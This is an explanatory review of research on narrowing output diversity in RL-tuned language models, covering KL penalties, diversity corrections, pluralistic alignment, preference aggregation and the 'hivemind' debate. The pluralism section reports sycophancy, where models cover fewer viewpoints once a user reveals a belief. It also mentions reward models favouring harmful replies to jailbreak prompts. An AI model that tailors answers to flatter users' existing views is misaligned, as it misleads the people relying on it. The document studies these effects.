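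In drug discovery, where a model proposes molecules, MARA found 4% to 12% more unique high-scoring molecules than REINVENT, an established method. These molecules fell into about the same number of structurally distinct groups as REINVENT's, or slightly fewer.

MARA ignores differences in quality above the threshold and gives the largest bonus to the least likely replies that reach it. GX-Chen and colleagues note that this effectively relaxes the KL penalty for high-reward replies. This is fairly safe when a program checks the answers. But when a reward model mistakenly gives garbled text a high score, the text may have a very low reference probability and so receive a very large bonus, which defeats the purpose of the KL penalty.

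### How training can collapse before it reaches the optimum

Most of the collapsed runs in the 1-or-2 experiment settled on 1, which the starting model already preferred. The others settled on 2, which the optimum cannot explain. When the rewards are equal, the optimum always gives 1 a higher probability than 2, so a model that outputs only 2 has not reached it.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, look for the cause in the way training proceeds. They analyse a simplified model that has one adjustable score for each possible outcome, converts the scores into probabilities, and moves steadily in the direction that raises average reward. Call an outcome's reward minus the current average its advantage, a. For any two outcomes i and j, the logarithm of their probability ratio then changes at the rate

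p_i a_i − p_j a_j.

Each outcome's update is its probability times its advantage, so a common outcome gains more than a rare one with the same reward. If two valid replies have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.02 and wrong answers have the other 0.38, both valid replies have an advantage of 0.38, but the first gets an update of 0.228 and the second only 0.0076. Solving the equation for this case shows that the odds between them rise from 30 to 1 to about 230 to 1 once 99% of replies are valid, and to about 720 to 1 at 99.9%. At the optimum with a KL penalty, the odds would still be 30 to 1.

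Sinha and colleagues describe the process as exponential growth that inevitably ends in collapse, whatever the optimisation algorithm, but this overstates what the equation implies when rewards are equal. As wrong answers disappear, valid replies lose their advantage over the average, so the drift continues but slows. The theorem also assumes plain gradient ascent on separate scores, whereas a real language model's parameters affect many replies at once.

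Random sampling is another source of drift. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) analyses how two reinforcement learning algorithms, REINFORCE and GRPO, learn to choose among several equally good answers and one bad one. GRPO samples a group of replies to the same request and compares each reward with the group's average. The paper proves that without a KL penalty, and with small enough training steps, either algorithm converges to a single answer with probability 1. Lambert observes that many developers of reasoning models have dropped the penalty, so the case without it also occurs in practice.

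The penalty therefore protects some variety, even though its optimum can be narrow. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) reports that diversity declined continuously without a penalty. Adding one preserved part of the base model's diversity but lowered accuracy on the training tasks. Sinha and colleagues accept that a penalty opposes collapse, but they place the problem in the reward term and think developers must tune the penalty to counter it. GX-Chen and colleagues hold that the reward and the penalty together define the target, and that this target needs to change.

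A low β can also cause trouble when a model cannot represent its ideal target, which for checked answers is roughly the reference model with the wrong answers removed. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers this case, in which training can only approximate the target. For example, one reachable version of the model might be broad, with 98% validity and a divergence of 0.4 from the reference model, and another might be narrow, with 99% validity and a divergence of 2.9. At β = 0.01, the objective is 0.976 for the broad version and 0.961 for the narrow one. At β = 0.001, it is 0.980 and 0.987, so the narrow version scores higher because of one percentage point of validity. The paper presents this as a qualitative prediction, which would mean that weakening the penalty can narrow a model even when all correct answers earn the same reward.

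### Dividing the reward by an outcome's frequency

Sinha and colleagues divide each outcome's reward by its probability to stop common outcomes from reinforcing themselves. They call this inverse probability scaling. In their simplified model, it has a stable solution in which each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward, so outcomes with equal rewards are equally likely.

The algorithm estimates the probability from a group of samples. Suppose 12 of 16 replies give the common correct answer, one gives the rare correct answer and three are wrong. The common answer has a frequency of 0.75, so its reward of 1 becomes 1.33. The rare answer has a frequency of 1/16, so its reward would become 16. Such large values make training unstable, so the method sets a minimum for the frequency it divides by. With a minimum of 0.2, the rare answer's reward is 5. The rest of GRPO is unchanged.

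The researchers tested this on HypoSpace, a benchmark in which every problem has a known, finite set of correct answers. The table gives the percentage of those answers that appeared in samples from the trained models. Both methods used a KL penalty and the same number of samples.

| Task | Ordinary GRPO | With inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs that fit experimental data | 16.0% | 43.9% |
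| Three-dimensional structures that fit a view from above | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Logical rules that fit genetic observations | 9.5% | 60.7% |

These are large gains in a direct measure of coverage. The causal result comes from the best of 15 combinations of group size and minimum frequency, and the others gave between 17.6% and 42.2%. With groups of four samples, the method did little better than ordinary GRPO.

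Inverse probability scaling also requires a way to tell when two replies are the same outcome. This is easy for causal graphs but harder for short stories. Sixteen stories would normally have sixteen different texts, each with a frequency of 1/16, so the scaling would treat them all alike unless developers first grouped them by plot or theme. *Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (2026) extends the approach to continuous outcomes, where exact repeats do not occur.

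Sinha and colleagues also compared their method with REINVENT on the two molecular tasks that GX-Chen and colleagues had used, and reported much larger improvements. But on one task, REINVENT found 5,433 high-scoring molecules in the earlier paper and only one in the later paper. The test conditions must have differed considerably, so the results don't show which correction is better.

### Departures from the raters' preferences

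On matters of taste or opinion, equal probabilities may be the wrong goal. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that a model should give such replies in the proportions in which people prefer them. If 51% of raters prefer one reply and 49% the other, maximising reward with no penalty leads the model to give the first every time, even if the reward model captures the split perfectly.

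A KL penalty does not solve this. The optimum's odds are the raters' odds raised to the power 1/β, multiplied by the reference model's odds. Suppose 60% of raters prefer reply A to reply B:

| β | Reference model's split, A to B | Optimum's share for A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 to 50 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 50 to 50 | 98% |
| 1 | 90 to 10 | 93% |
| 1 | 10 to 90 | 14% |

The optimum is guaranteed to match the raters' preferences only when β is 1 and the reference model gives all replies equal probability, which no real language model does. In the last row, the optimum favours the reply that most raters rejected. When the reference model's split is close to 100 to 0, the raters' preferences hardly affect the result, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse. They prove that replacing KL with another measure of distance from the same broad family does not remove the reference model's influence,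 which is consistent with what GX-Chen and colleagues found about forward KL.

For evidence, they generated pairs of replies to the same prompts with Llama 2 7B and OPT-1.3B. The reference model's probabilities for the two replies in a pair usually split close to 100 to 0, while the reward model's splits were much less extreme. They suspect that length partly explains this, because a reply's probability shrinks with every extra token. The comparison is a poor guide to how often a model expresses a view, because that depends on the total probability of all the ways of wording it, and one wording can be extremely rare even if the view is common.

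Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which makes the model's odds between any two replies equal to the raters' odds. Applying the bonus to every reply made OPT-1.3B produce unreadable text, because it also encourages the vast number of meaningless replies. They therefore applied it only to replies to which the reference model assigns a reasonably high probability, and kept a KL penalty for the rest.

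At β = 1, this reduced the mismatch with the reward model's preferences by 29% for Llama 2 7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B. The Llama model's replies more than doubled in average length, and their reported entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79 at the recommended setting. Matching the preferences between pairs of replies more closely therefore did not make the text more varied.

The three corrections would also give the same pair of replies different probabilities. If raters prefer A to B 60% of the time, A's reward is about 0.4 higher than B's. Preference matching would give A 60% of the probability, and MARA would give each reply half if both reach the threshold. Inverse probability scaling samples replies in proportion to their rewards, so its result depends on where the reward scale starts. Rewards of 2.4 and 2.0 would give A 55%, while rewards of 0.5 and 0.1 would give it 83%, although both pairs of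 rewards predict the same rater choices. Sampling in proportion to reward therefore makes more sense for checked answers, where zero means failure, than for preference scores.

Preference matching also has a drawback, because sampling in proportion to demand satisfies fewer people who ask only once, as the earlier example with four kinds of reply showed. Xiao and colleagues recommend preference matching only for prompts with no single correct answer.

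### Raters' preference for familiar wording

All these analyses take the reward as given. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that the data behind it already favour a few replies, because people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. They call this typicality bias. Using a base model's probability as a measure of how typical a text is, they write the reward as

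r(y) = r_true(y) + α ln π_ref(y),

where r_true is the reply's real usefulness and α is the strength of the bias. They also include a term that depends only on the request, which cancels out. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ · exp(r_true(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

If α is above zero, γ is above 1. Among equally useful replies, this has the same effect as lowering the temperature to 1/γ, so the common replies become more common. This effect explains why preference tuning would narrow the choice among equally good replies instead of preserving the reference model's proportions, a question the equal-reward case left open. Zhang and colleagues stress that even a perfectly accurate reward model would not prevent this, since it would reproduce the raters' bias.

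To measure α, they used HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for each reply's correctness and helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of replies to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and tested whether the more typical reply was rated more helpful. They estimated α at 0.57 using Llama 3.1 405B to measure typicality and at 0.65 using another base model, GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. The odds of being judged more helpful rose by 42% to 47% with each standard deviation of typicality. They also found the bias across all 28,283 pairs after adjusting for correctness, with α between 0.46 and 0.49.

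Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token, but the formula for γ uses the log-probability of the whole reply, so their estimate must first be divided by the reply's length. Without that correction, α = 0.57 and β = 0.1 would give γ = 6.7, and odds of 30 to 1 would become about 8 billion to 1. For replies of 100 tokens, the corrected α is 0.0057, which gives γ = 1.057 and raises the odds to only about 36 to 1. At β = 0.01 they would be about 210 to 1. The bias can therefore have a modest or a severe effect, depending on the length of the reply and the strength of the penalty.

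Equally correct replies can also differ in quality. A clearly written reply may be both more predictable and more helpful, in which case raters are rewarding clarity. Length could also contribute, since Cheng and colleagues found that base models' longer replies tend to be more predictable per token, and raters may like longer replies for reasons other than predictability.

In a broader check, Zhang and colleagues took 2,500 pairs from each of four other preference datasets and used five base models to measure typicality. The preferred reply was more typical in 52% to 62% of pairs, depending on the dataset and the model. This check did not control for correctness, and in one dataset GPT-4 rather than people chose the preferred replies.

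*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that collecting more preferences of the same kind would not remove the bias. It also finds that supervised fine-tuning has no inherent tendency to make replies less varied. Depending on the model and the dataset, it can leave replies more or less varied than the target, and it can correct either too much or too little variety.

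Typicality bias cannot fully explain narrowing, because models also collapse when no one rates their replies. In the 1-or-2 experiment, the model collapsed even though a program gave both numbers the same reward. Zhang and colleagues present the bias as adding to the algorithm's effects, and the formula supports this, since a smaller β increases γ. Their remedy changes the prompt without changing the training.

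## The view that one best reply cannot serve people who want different things

On this view, raters would still disagree even if developers removed typicality bias from their data and trained a model to the optimum, because people want different things from the same request. A question about changing careers may come from someone who wants encouragement or from someone who wants to hear the risks. Both intentions are reasonable, but a reply written for one person will disappoint the other, so better training cannot produce a single reply that gives both what they want.

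Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, object that preference tuning fits a model to an average person and treats the differences between people as noise. They want developers to treat those differences as information. They argue that a general-purpose model has to suit people with different goals, and that many societies value living with competing views for its own sake. They also cite evidence that many models have perspectives that lean male, White, American, liberal and wealthy, which suggests that the average is not neutral.

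Pluralists can accept that always giving the most popular kind of reply satisfies the most people when each person asks only once, but they object to who gets left out. A devout user or a low-income student may differ from the majority on many requests, and a model that follows the majority will fail them repeatedly. If minority preferences were scattered at random, these failures would be spread across all users.

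### Three forms of pluralism

Sorensen and colleagues define three things a pluralistic model could do. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* illustrates them with one question, whether a city should expand its car-free streets, and three invented positions: expand them broadly, expand them with exemptions, or keep current access.

In Overton pluralism, a single reply presents every reasonable answer, so a reply about the streets would set out all three positions. The name comes from the Overton window, the political science term for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable. In the roadmap, an answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a large part of the population would agree with it. This form suits advice and contested questions, but it needs room for a long reply.

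Steerable pluralism means that a model faithfully adopts a perspective when a user asks for it. For example, if a user asks for an answer that prioritizes people with limited mobility, the model should apply that priority throughout its reply. This is useful for writing assistance and in personal settings, but a model told to represent a group may stereotype it.

Distributional pluralism means that a model gives each answer as often as people in a chosen population do. If 50% of residents want broad expansion, 30% want exemptions and 20% want no change, then 100 separate replies should split roughly 50, 30 and 20. Researchers who use models to try out a survey need this, but a customer-support desk doesn't. Someone always has to decide which population the model should match.

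A model cannot maximise all three forms at once. If every reply covers all three positions on the streets, the replies do not vary across samples, and a reader cannot tell which position is popular unless the reply gives the shares. If each reply takes one position, chosen as often as its share of support, each reader sees only one of the three. Sorensen and colleagues accept that these two forms may conflict. This fits Lake and colleagues' finding that tuned models' replies covered more sides but were also more alike.

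Adapting to the user can also narrow the range of views a reply covers. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) breaks real discussions into claims and checks how many of them a model's reply covers. Coverage fell when the user revealed a belief, which the paper attributes to sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they already think. Mentioning a belief is not necessarily asking for a reply written from that perspective, so a model needs to distinguish the two.

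Matching a whole population can hide errors about the groups within it. Suppose two groups are equally large, and 80% of the first and 20% of the second prefer option A. A model that swaps these percentages still gives A half the time overall, so it matches the population perfectly but is 60 percentage points wrong about each group. Asking it for one group's view would reveal the error. The survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* found tests of steerable and distributional pluralism for particular countries and social groups, but no qualifying work that did the same for Overton pluralism.

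The same model can also behave differently in different roles. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) found that models gave balanced answers to questions without a consensus and argued well for whichever side they were assigned, but took definite positions when asked to judge. As judges, they tended to say that cranberry juice doesn't help prevent urinary infections, although results are mixed. Developers often use models in place of human raters, so a model that gives users balanced answers could still, as a rater, push another model towards one side.

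### Hidden context in preference comparisons

The standard reward model receives a request and a reply, but no information about the person who judged the reply. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the model's input. This includes who the rater is, what instructions they had, and temporary influences such as a mistake or a mood.

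Their main theorem is that a reward model fitted to such data ranks replies by Borda count if raters compare every pair of replies equally often. A reply's Borda count is the average share of comparisons it wins against the others. Borda count is also an old voting rule, so pooling the raters' comparisons amounts to holding an election.

In an invented example, students ask how to pay for college. Reply A covers scholarships based on grades, reply C covers grants for low-income students, and reply B covers some of each. From best to worst, 60% of raters rank the replies A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

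| Reply | Chosen over A | Chosen over B | Chosen over C | Average | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.24 |
| B | 40% | | 100% | 70% | 1.55 |
| C | 40% | 0% | | 20% | 0 |

Most raters prefer A to B, and most prefer A to C, yet B gets the highest reward. This happens because each reply has a single reward, fitted to all its comparisons at once. The best fit makes each reply's predicted wins add up to its observed wins. For A, the fitted rewards predict a 42% chance of beating B and a 78% chance of beating C. Both predictions are wrong, but they average to the correct 60%. Raising a reply's reward always raises its predicted total, so B gets the highest reward because it has the most wins.

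Training then magnifies the difference. If the reference model gives A and B equal probability, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 produces B about 21 times as often as A. The outcome also depends on C, which neither group likes best. If developers had left C out of the comparisons, A would have won with 60%.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats this as a known weakness of Borda count, which can reject an option that beats every other one head to head. B is arguably the fairer choice here, since every rater ranks it first or second. The pluralist objection would apply to either winner, because the data contained two groups with different needs and the reward model keeps a single ranking that matches neither group's.

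Comparisons also don't record how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly from high-income families. Most customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students, so training removes it from the replies. If 80% of users lose 1 unit of benefit from reading about the grant and 20% gain 10 units, including it helps by 1.2 units on average, but replies that mention it lose 80% of the comparisons. The researchers prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone. They also point out that ignoring intensity can keep a small group with extreme preferences from dominating the result.

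Borda count also rewards people for misreporting their preferences. If the 60% in the example claimed to prefer C to B, the averages would be 60% for A, 50% for C and 40% for B, and A, their favourite, would win.

The theorem assumes unlimited data and a reward model flexible enough to give any reply any score. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* also reports an objection from Dai and Fleisig that an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model has endless possible replies and changes while raters are still comparing them. Disagreement between people causes harm when it depends systematically on what the reply contains. When it behaves like random error that affects every reply in the same way, the learned ranking generally agrees with the ranking by average benefit.

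Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models trained on an Anthropic dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful reply and others the more harmless one. The test used jailbreak prompts, which people write to trick a model into giving harmful help. The reward model trained only on harmlessness preferred the harmful reply in 3.7% of cases, the one trained only on helpfulness in 52.4%, and the one trained on both in 25.1%.

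Distributional preference learning predicts a range of scores for each reply instead of one score. The text could explain 0.89 of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two combined, so the method detected the mixture without labels. Judging replies by the bottom of the predicted range reduced one version's rate of preferring harmful replies from 32.1% to 13.4%, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness. This makes a reward model more cautious where raters disagree, but it does not identify which raters wanted what, so it cannot direct different replies to the two groups.

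### How many viewpoints one reply represents

A long reply can combine several views, but people who hold those views may not recognise them in it. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,208 people to match the US population by age, gender, ethnicity and party, and chose 60 questions about values and politics. For each of three questions, participants wrote their own view, rated from 1 to 5 how well replies from eight models represented it, and voted on at least ten statements by other participants.

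The researchers grouped participants by their voting patterns and treated each group as a viewpoint. A reply covers a viewpoint if the people in that group rate it at least 4 on average. The OvertonScore is the share of viewpoints covered, averaged over questions. On gun control, for example, the participants formed six groups. A reply that represented only the view that laws should be stricter, held by 61%, and a mixed position, held by 5%, would score 2/6, or 0.33. If viewpoints were weighted by their number of supporters, it would score 0.66.

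| | OvertonScore | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the eight models | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| One viewpoint covered per question | 0.169 | |
| Only the largest viewpoint covered | | 0.524 |
| Viewpoints covered by at least one model | 0.687 | 0.768 |

The models, which included GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, represented more than one viewpoint but fewer than half. On the weighted score, only DeepSeek V3 did better than a hypothetical reply that satisfied the largest group and nobody else, so the models often failed to satisfy the largest group, not only minorities. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that large groups may be harder to satisfy because their members differ more in how they rate the same reply.

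The last row supports using several models, since together they covered far more viewpoints than any one of them did. But about a third of the viewpoints were not adequately represented in any model's reply.

Small groups make these scores noisy. With 1,208 people answering three questions each, every question had about 60 participants, so the score for a viewpoint held by 5% comes from about three people. The score also depends on whether people feel represented, which is a stricter test than whether the reply mentions their view. A reply could describe a position accurately and still get a 3 from someone who wanted it stated with more conviction.

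Representing more views is different from appearing neutral. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared seven models' OvertonScores with people's judgments of the models' political slant from an earlier study, using 15 questions that the two studies shared. Models with higher OvertonScores tended to seem more slanted, with a correlation of −0.41. A correlation of that size among seven models could easily arise by chance, but the distinction makes sense, since a bland centrist reply can seem neutral while leaving out most positions. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) instead aims for approval from people on opposing sides of an issue. A refusal to answer would not meet that goal, even though it has no slant, because it would please neither side.

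### Repetition within one model and between models

The Overton benchmark used one reply per model and question. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, looked at many replies to the same request. From a public collection of real chatbot conversations, they selected about 26,000 requests that allow many good answers. They sent 100 of these to more than 70 models and reported detailed results for 25. Each model answered each request 50 times, at temperature 1 with a top-p cutoff of 0.9.

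To compare replies, the researchers converted each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Two texts with the same embedding have a similarity of 1. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's 50 replies to a request was above 0.8. For randomly paired replies to different requests, it was between 0.1 and 0.2.

Different models also gave similar replies, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used phrases such as "with bold, eye-catching" when asked to describe a collection of iPhone cases. Two models from Alibaba's Qwen family gave exactly the same motto for a self-help page.

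Jiang and colleagues also collected 31,250 human ratings and preferences, with 25 people judging each item. Raters often disagreed about which of two replies was better. Reward models matched the average human rating less well when people disagreed or thought the replies were about equally good. Part of this drop is unavoidable, because small differences are harder to predict. The drop still matters for narrowing, because a reward model that gives different scores to equally liked replies creates the kind of gap that a low β magnifies.

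Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that random pairs are too easy a comparison. Replies to different requests share no topic, vocabulary or format, so any two sensible replies to the same request will look similar by comparison. For a stricter baseline, they used replies from 43 of the original models and measured pairs that answer the same request with different ideas, such as a metaphor comparing time to a river and one comparing it to a thief. These pairs already had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8.

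Some of the effect remains in this test. Jiang and colleagues had reported that 61.2% of pairs were above 0.8 even under min-p sampling, two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. The current version of their paper also describes the random pairs as only a reference for the scale.

The two teams disagree most clearly about the paper's best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time. In a two-dimensional plot, Jiang and colleagues saw two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues used a language model to label the comparisons in 2,150 of the original replies. A river appeared in 90.2% of them, weaving in only 3.3%, and many other comparisons in fewer still. Among 750 replies from 15 newer models, a river appeared in 80.5%. The plot was misleading, but the replies are hardly more varied than it suggested. At the 90.2% rate, two independent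 replies would both mention a river about four times in five.

People have also long compared time to a river, and neither team has a matched set of human answers, so it is unclear whether the models are narrower than people or merely reflect them. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online, but suspected that most of the submissions came from language models. *Where Models Concentrate and Humans Spread* proposes mapping the range of real human responses and checking which parts of that range a model's answers cover.

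In a narrower comparison of models with people, Sorensen and colleagues measured how closely base and tuned versions of older models matched national survey answers, using a distance that is zero when two distributions are identical. For US respondents, tuning increased the distance from 0.36 to 0.52 for Gemma 7B and from 0.37 to 0.53 for Llama 2 13B. The two GPT-3 models differed much less, with distances of 0.40 and 0.42.

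Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, separated real differences between individuals from random variation. They had ten 7-billion-parameter models simulate many different people, and asked each simulated person twice which colour they associate with a word. If individuals differ, two people's answers should be further apart than one person's two answers. No model came close to human diversity on this measure or on a second one based on judgements of similarity. Models with preference tuning generally did worse than their counterparts without it. These models are now old and small, but the method addresses the pluralists' concern better than counting different outputs does, because a model's outputs can vary at random without representing anyone.

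### Effects on many users

A narrow reply matters more when it replaces many separate sources. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) measured how many different claims about the world people would encounter if they asked language models instead of searching the web. They tested 27 models released between late 2022 and 2025 on 155 topics, including nuclear weapons, K-pop, and historical events and figures from 12 countries. They asked about each topic in 200 ways taken from real users' requests, such as "write me an essay about" the topic.

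This produced 1.7 million replies, which a language model broke down into 70 million claims. A second program grouped claims that imply each other, so that two wordings of one fact counted once. After adjusting for how completely each sample covered a model's range, the researchers computed e^H over the groups, the effective number used earlier for replies. For comparison, they applied the method to the top 40 Google results for each topic.

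Search results contained an effective 3,110 claims per topic, against 2,621 for GPT-5, the most varied model. Search was 18.7% more varied than GPT-5, so GPT-5 was about 16% less varied than search. The University of Copenhagen's press release, *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), instead gives 18.7% as GPT-5's shortfall. The true gap is probably larger than either figure, since the researchers could not fully adjust the search sample and describe their estimate as a minimum.

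Newer models made more varied claims than older ones in every family except Qwen. GPT-5 and Gemma 3 showed the largest gains from one generation to the next. Wright and colleagues present this as evidence against the idea that models' diversity is stuck at a low level or getting worse. The result is compatible with the findings about preference tuning, because it compares successive releases, not the stages of training within one release.

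On average, small models produced an effective 405 more claims per topic than large ones. Giving a model relevant web passages before it answered added about 657, but the gain was much smaller for topics from some countries than from others, probably because the researchers ran their searches from the United States.

English Wikipedia articles were better represented in the models' claims than local-language articles for five of eight countries, and local-language articles were not better represented to a statistically significant degree for any country. The models answered in English, so a local user writing in another language might get different claims. But an English-speaking reader who asks about another country's history is more likely to get the account that English speakers have written. Total variety can therefore grow while some communities' knowledge remains missing.

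The comparison with search concerns people as a group. One person may learn more from a long chatbot reply than from a single web page. Wright and colleagues use the term "knowledge collapse" for the risk that millions of people read the same subset of claims and then write, teach and publish from it. Later models and search results would draw on that writing.

*AI与人* (刘, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, summarises a September 2026 report in *Nature* on evidence that models change what people write. One study of more than 400,000 scientific papers found that papers became more alike in content and style after ChatGPT's release. In another, Indian and American participants wrote with AI autocomplete. Writing became more similar within each country, the Indian participants' wording also moved towards American usage, and descriptions of Diwali, the Hindu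 festival of lights, became generic.

The article also describes an experiment, reported by the information scientist Mor Naaman, in which researchers secretly biased an autocomplete system for or against social media. Participants' writing shifted in the same direction, and their opinions were still affected weeks later. This experiment is stronger evidence of cause than the survey of papers, because many other things changed in science over the years the survey covers.

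The article's most direct comparison of people with models comes from Emily Wenger, a computer scientist at Duke University. In tests of divergent thinking, which ask for many unusual ideas, answers from 22 models were individually more original than those from 102 people, but they were also more similar to one another. A user might therefore be pleased with an original idea from such a model while many other users receive a similar one.

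### False balance and the resilience of cultures

One objection to pluralism is that a model giving a range of answers can present an error as an opinion. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge this risk, which journalists call false balance. Their definition of a reasonable answer makes the risk hard to avoid, because an answer can qualify through popularity alone. If a third of a population believes a false claim about vaccines, and the evidence against it is not conclusive, a model might list the claim beside the medical consensus as though the two were equally sound.

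They suggest stating how much support or certainty each answer has, but note that models struggle to do this. Models would also have to distinguish popular support from evidence, since a popular claim can have very little evidence behind it. A reply could then report that many people hold a view and explain why the evidence is against it. Someone who holds that view might still not feel represented, so the reply could lose points on the Overton benchmark.

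Poole-Dayan and colleagues mostly avoid this problem by choosing questions that facts alone cannot settle. But Wright and colleagues' measure counts both true and false claims, so some of the extra variety in search results could be misinformation. They accept that claim diversity needs to be read alongside accuracy. The pluralist case is strongest for values and personal circumstances, and weaker for politically contested facts.

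Another reply is that culture may not become uniform even though models produce similar text. In the *Nature* report summarised by 刘, the cognitive anthropologist Alberto Acerbi argues from the history of globalisation that new small-scale cultures keep appearing even as large-scale measures of diversity, such as the number of languages, decline. The article attributes this to people's desire to be distinctive. Many writers now avoid words and sentence patterns that sound like AI, partly because they fear readers will mistake their work for a machine's.

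That reaction may protect style better than knowledge. Writers can avoid a phrase they have seen too often, but they cannot easily notice a viewpoint or local history that no reply mentioned. Acerbi's argument also concerns culture as a whole over long periods, and new cultures appearing elsewhere do not help a student who never learned about a grant.

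## The view that breadth should fit the request

On the fourth view, how much a model should vary its replies depends on the request. It should give one answer when only one is valid, vary its replies when many are, and ask when it cannot tell what the user meant. For example, a student who asks for a grant's application deadline needs one date, but may need to hear about several options when asking how to pay for college.

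People who hold this view can accept much of the other three views. They can put reliability first for the deadline and coverage first for the random city, and match each of the three forms of pluralism to the requests it suits. The hard part is working out how broad a particular request is.

### Generation space size

Yu, Jabbar and colleagues treat too little variety and too much as two directions of the same error. In *Generation Space Size* (2025), they define two sets for a prompt p. G_t(p) contains all the correct outputs, and G_m(p) contains the outputs that model m would produce. Both sets count meanings, so two wordings of one answer are a single output. The model's miscalibration is the difference in size:

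ε_m(p) = |G_m(p)| − |G_t(p)|.

If a request has 1,000 correct outputs and the model produces five of them, the error is −995. If a question has one correct answer and the model gives three different answers on different tries, the error is +2, and at least two of them are wrong.

Nobody can count all the correct replies to a request like "generate an email", which make up its generation space. But that space must be larger than the one for "generate an email that contains the word Sam", because every email that contains the word Sam is also an email. The researchers built 9,300 pairs of prompts on this principle. Some pairs add requirements to a request or join several requests with "or". Others lengthen a list of options, or contrast a request for a poem about the moon with a request for anything that is not a poem about the moon. A measure of breadth gets a pair right if it gives the broader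 prompt the higher value, so guessing would score 50%.

The team compared eight measures on five instruction-tuned models, drawing ten replies per prompt. Two versions of EigenScore, which other researchers had designed to detect invented facts, performed best. EigenScore turns each reply into an embedding and computes the embeddings' covariance matrix, which describes how far they spread and in which directions. The score is the logarithm of that matrix's determinant. A determinant works like a volume, so the score is high when the replies spread out in many directions of meaning.

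One version averages the model's internal embeddings over its layers and tokens. The other gives the finished text to a separate embedding model, so it isn't really an internal measure. The table compares the accuracy of both versions with two simpler measures, how much wording the replies share and perplexity (how improbable the text is under the model that wrote it).

| Model | EigenScore, internal | EigenScore, separate model | Shared wording | Perplexity |
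|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 72.4% | 71.7% | 66.5% | 60.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 63.0% | 59.5% | 60.8% | 39.5% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 64.8% | 74.7% | 61.5% | 51.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 59.0% | 60.4% | 55.5% | 51.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 61.3% | 58.6% | 51.8% | 47.7% |

Even the best measures are far from reliable. When a measure orders two prompts wrongly, the measure may be inaccurate, or the model's replies may have varied more on the narrower prompt. Yu and colleagues rank the measures by assuming that each model's breadth is close enough to the true breadth, then use the same scores to rank the models. The smallest Qwen3 model scored higher than the largest on seven of the eight measures, which suggests that a bigger model doesn't necessarily fit its breadth to the request better. All five models are small, though, with at most 8 billion parameters.

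The researchers also point out that the size of the generation space doesn't depend on what the replies say. A model that gives the same wrong deadline every time has a generation space of one, which is the right size for a question with one correct answer.

### What counts as a different reply

Deciding how much replies should vary requires knowing which differences matter for the request. Two solutions to an equation should differ in method but not in the answer. Two stories that differ only in vocabulary are hardly different. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, sort requests into eight kinds, each with its own test of a meaningful difference.

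| Kind of request | Example | Meaningful difference |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | The largest Spanish-speaking country | None |
| Several correct answers | Name one Spanish-speaking country | Another correct answer |
| Random choice | Roll an imaginary die | Another option |
| Problem with one solution | How many divisors 196 has | Another method |
| Problem with many solutions | Design a comfortable room that uses little energy | Another solution or method |
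| Encyclopedia question | Why Isaac Newton is famous | Another factual perspective |
| Creative writing | Tell a riddle | Another tone, genre, theme or structure |
| Advice or opinion | A good Mother's Day gift | Another view |

They then had models first identify which of the eight categories a request belonged to, and then answer it using an instruction written for that category. For a mathematics problem, they told the model that there is only one correct answer and asked for different strategies. The researchers compared this method with generic requests for "different" responses and with ordinary sampling at several temperatures. They used 344 prompts and five models, and collected five replies per prompt with each method.

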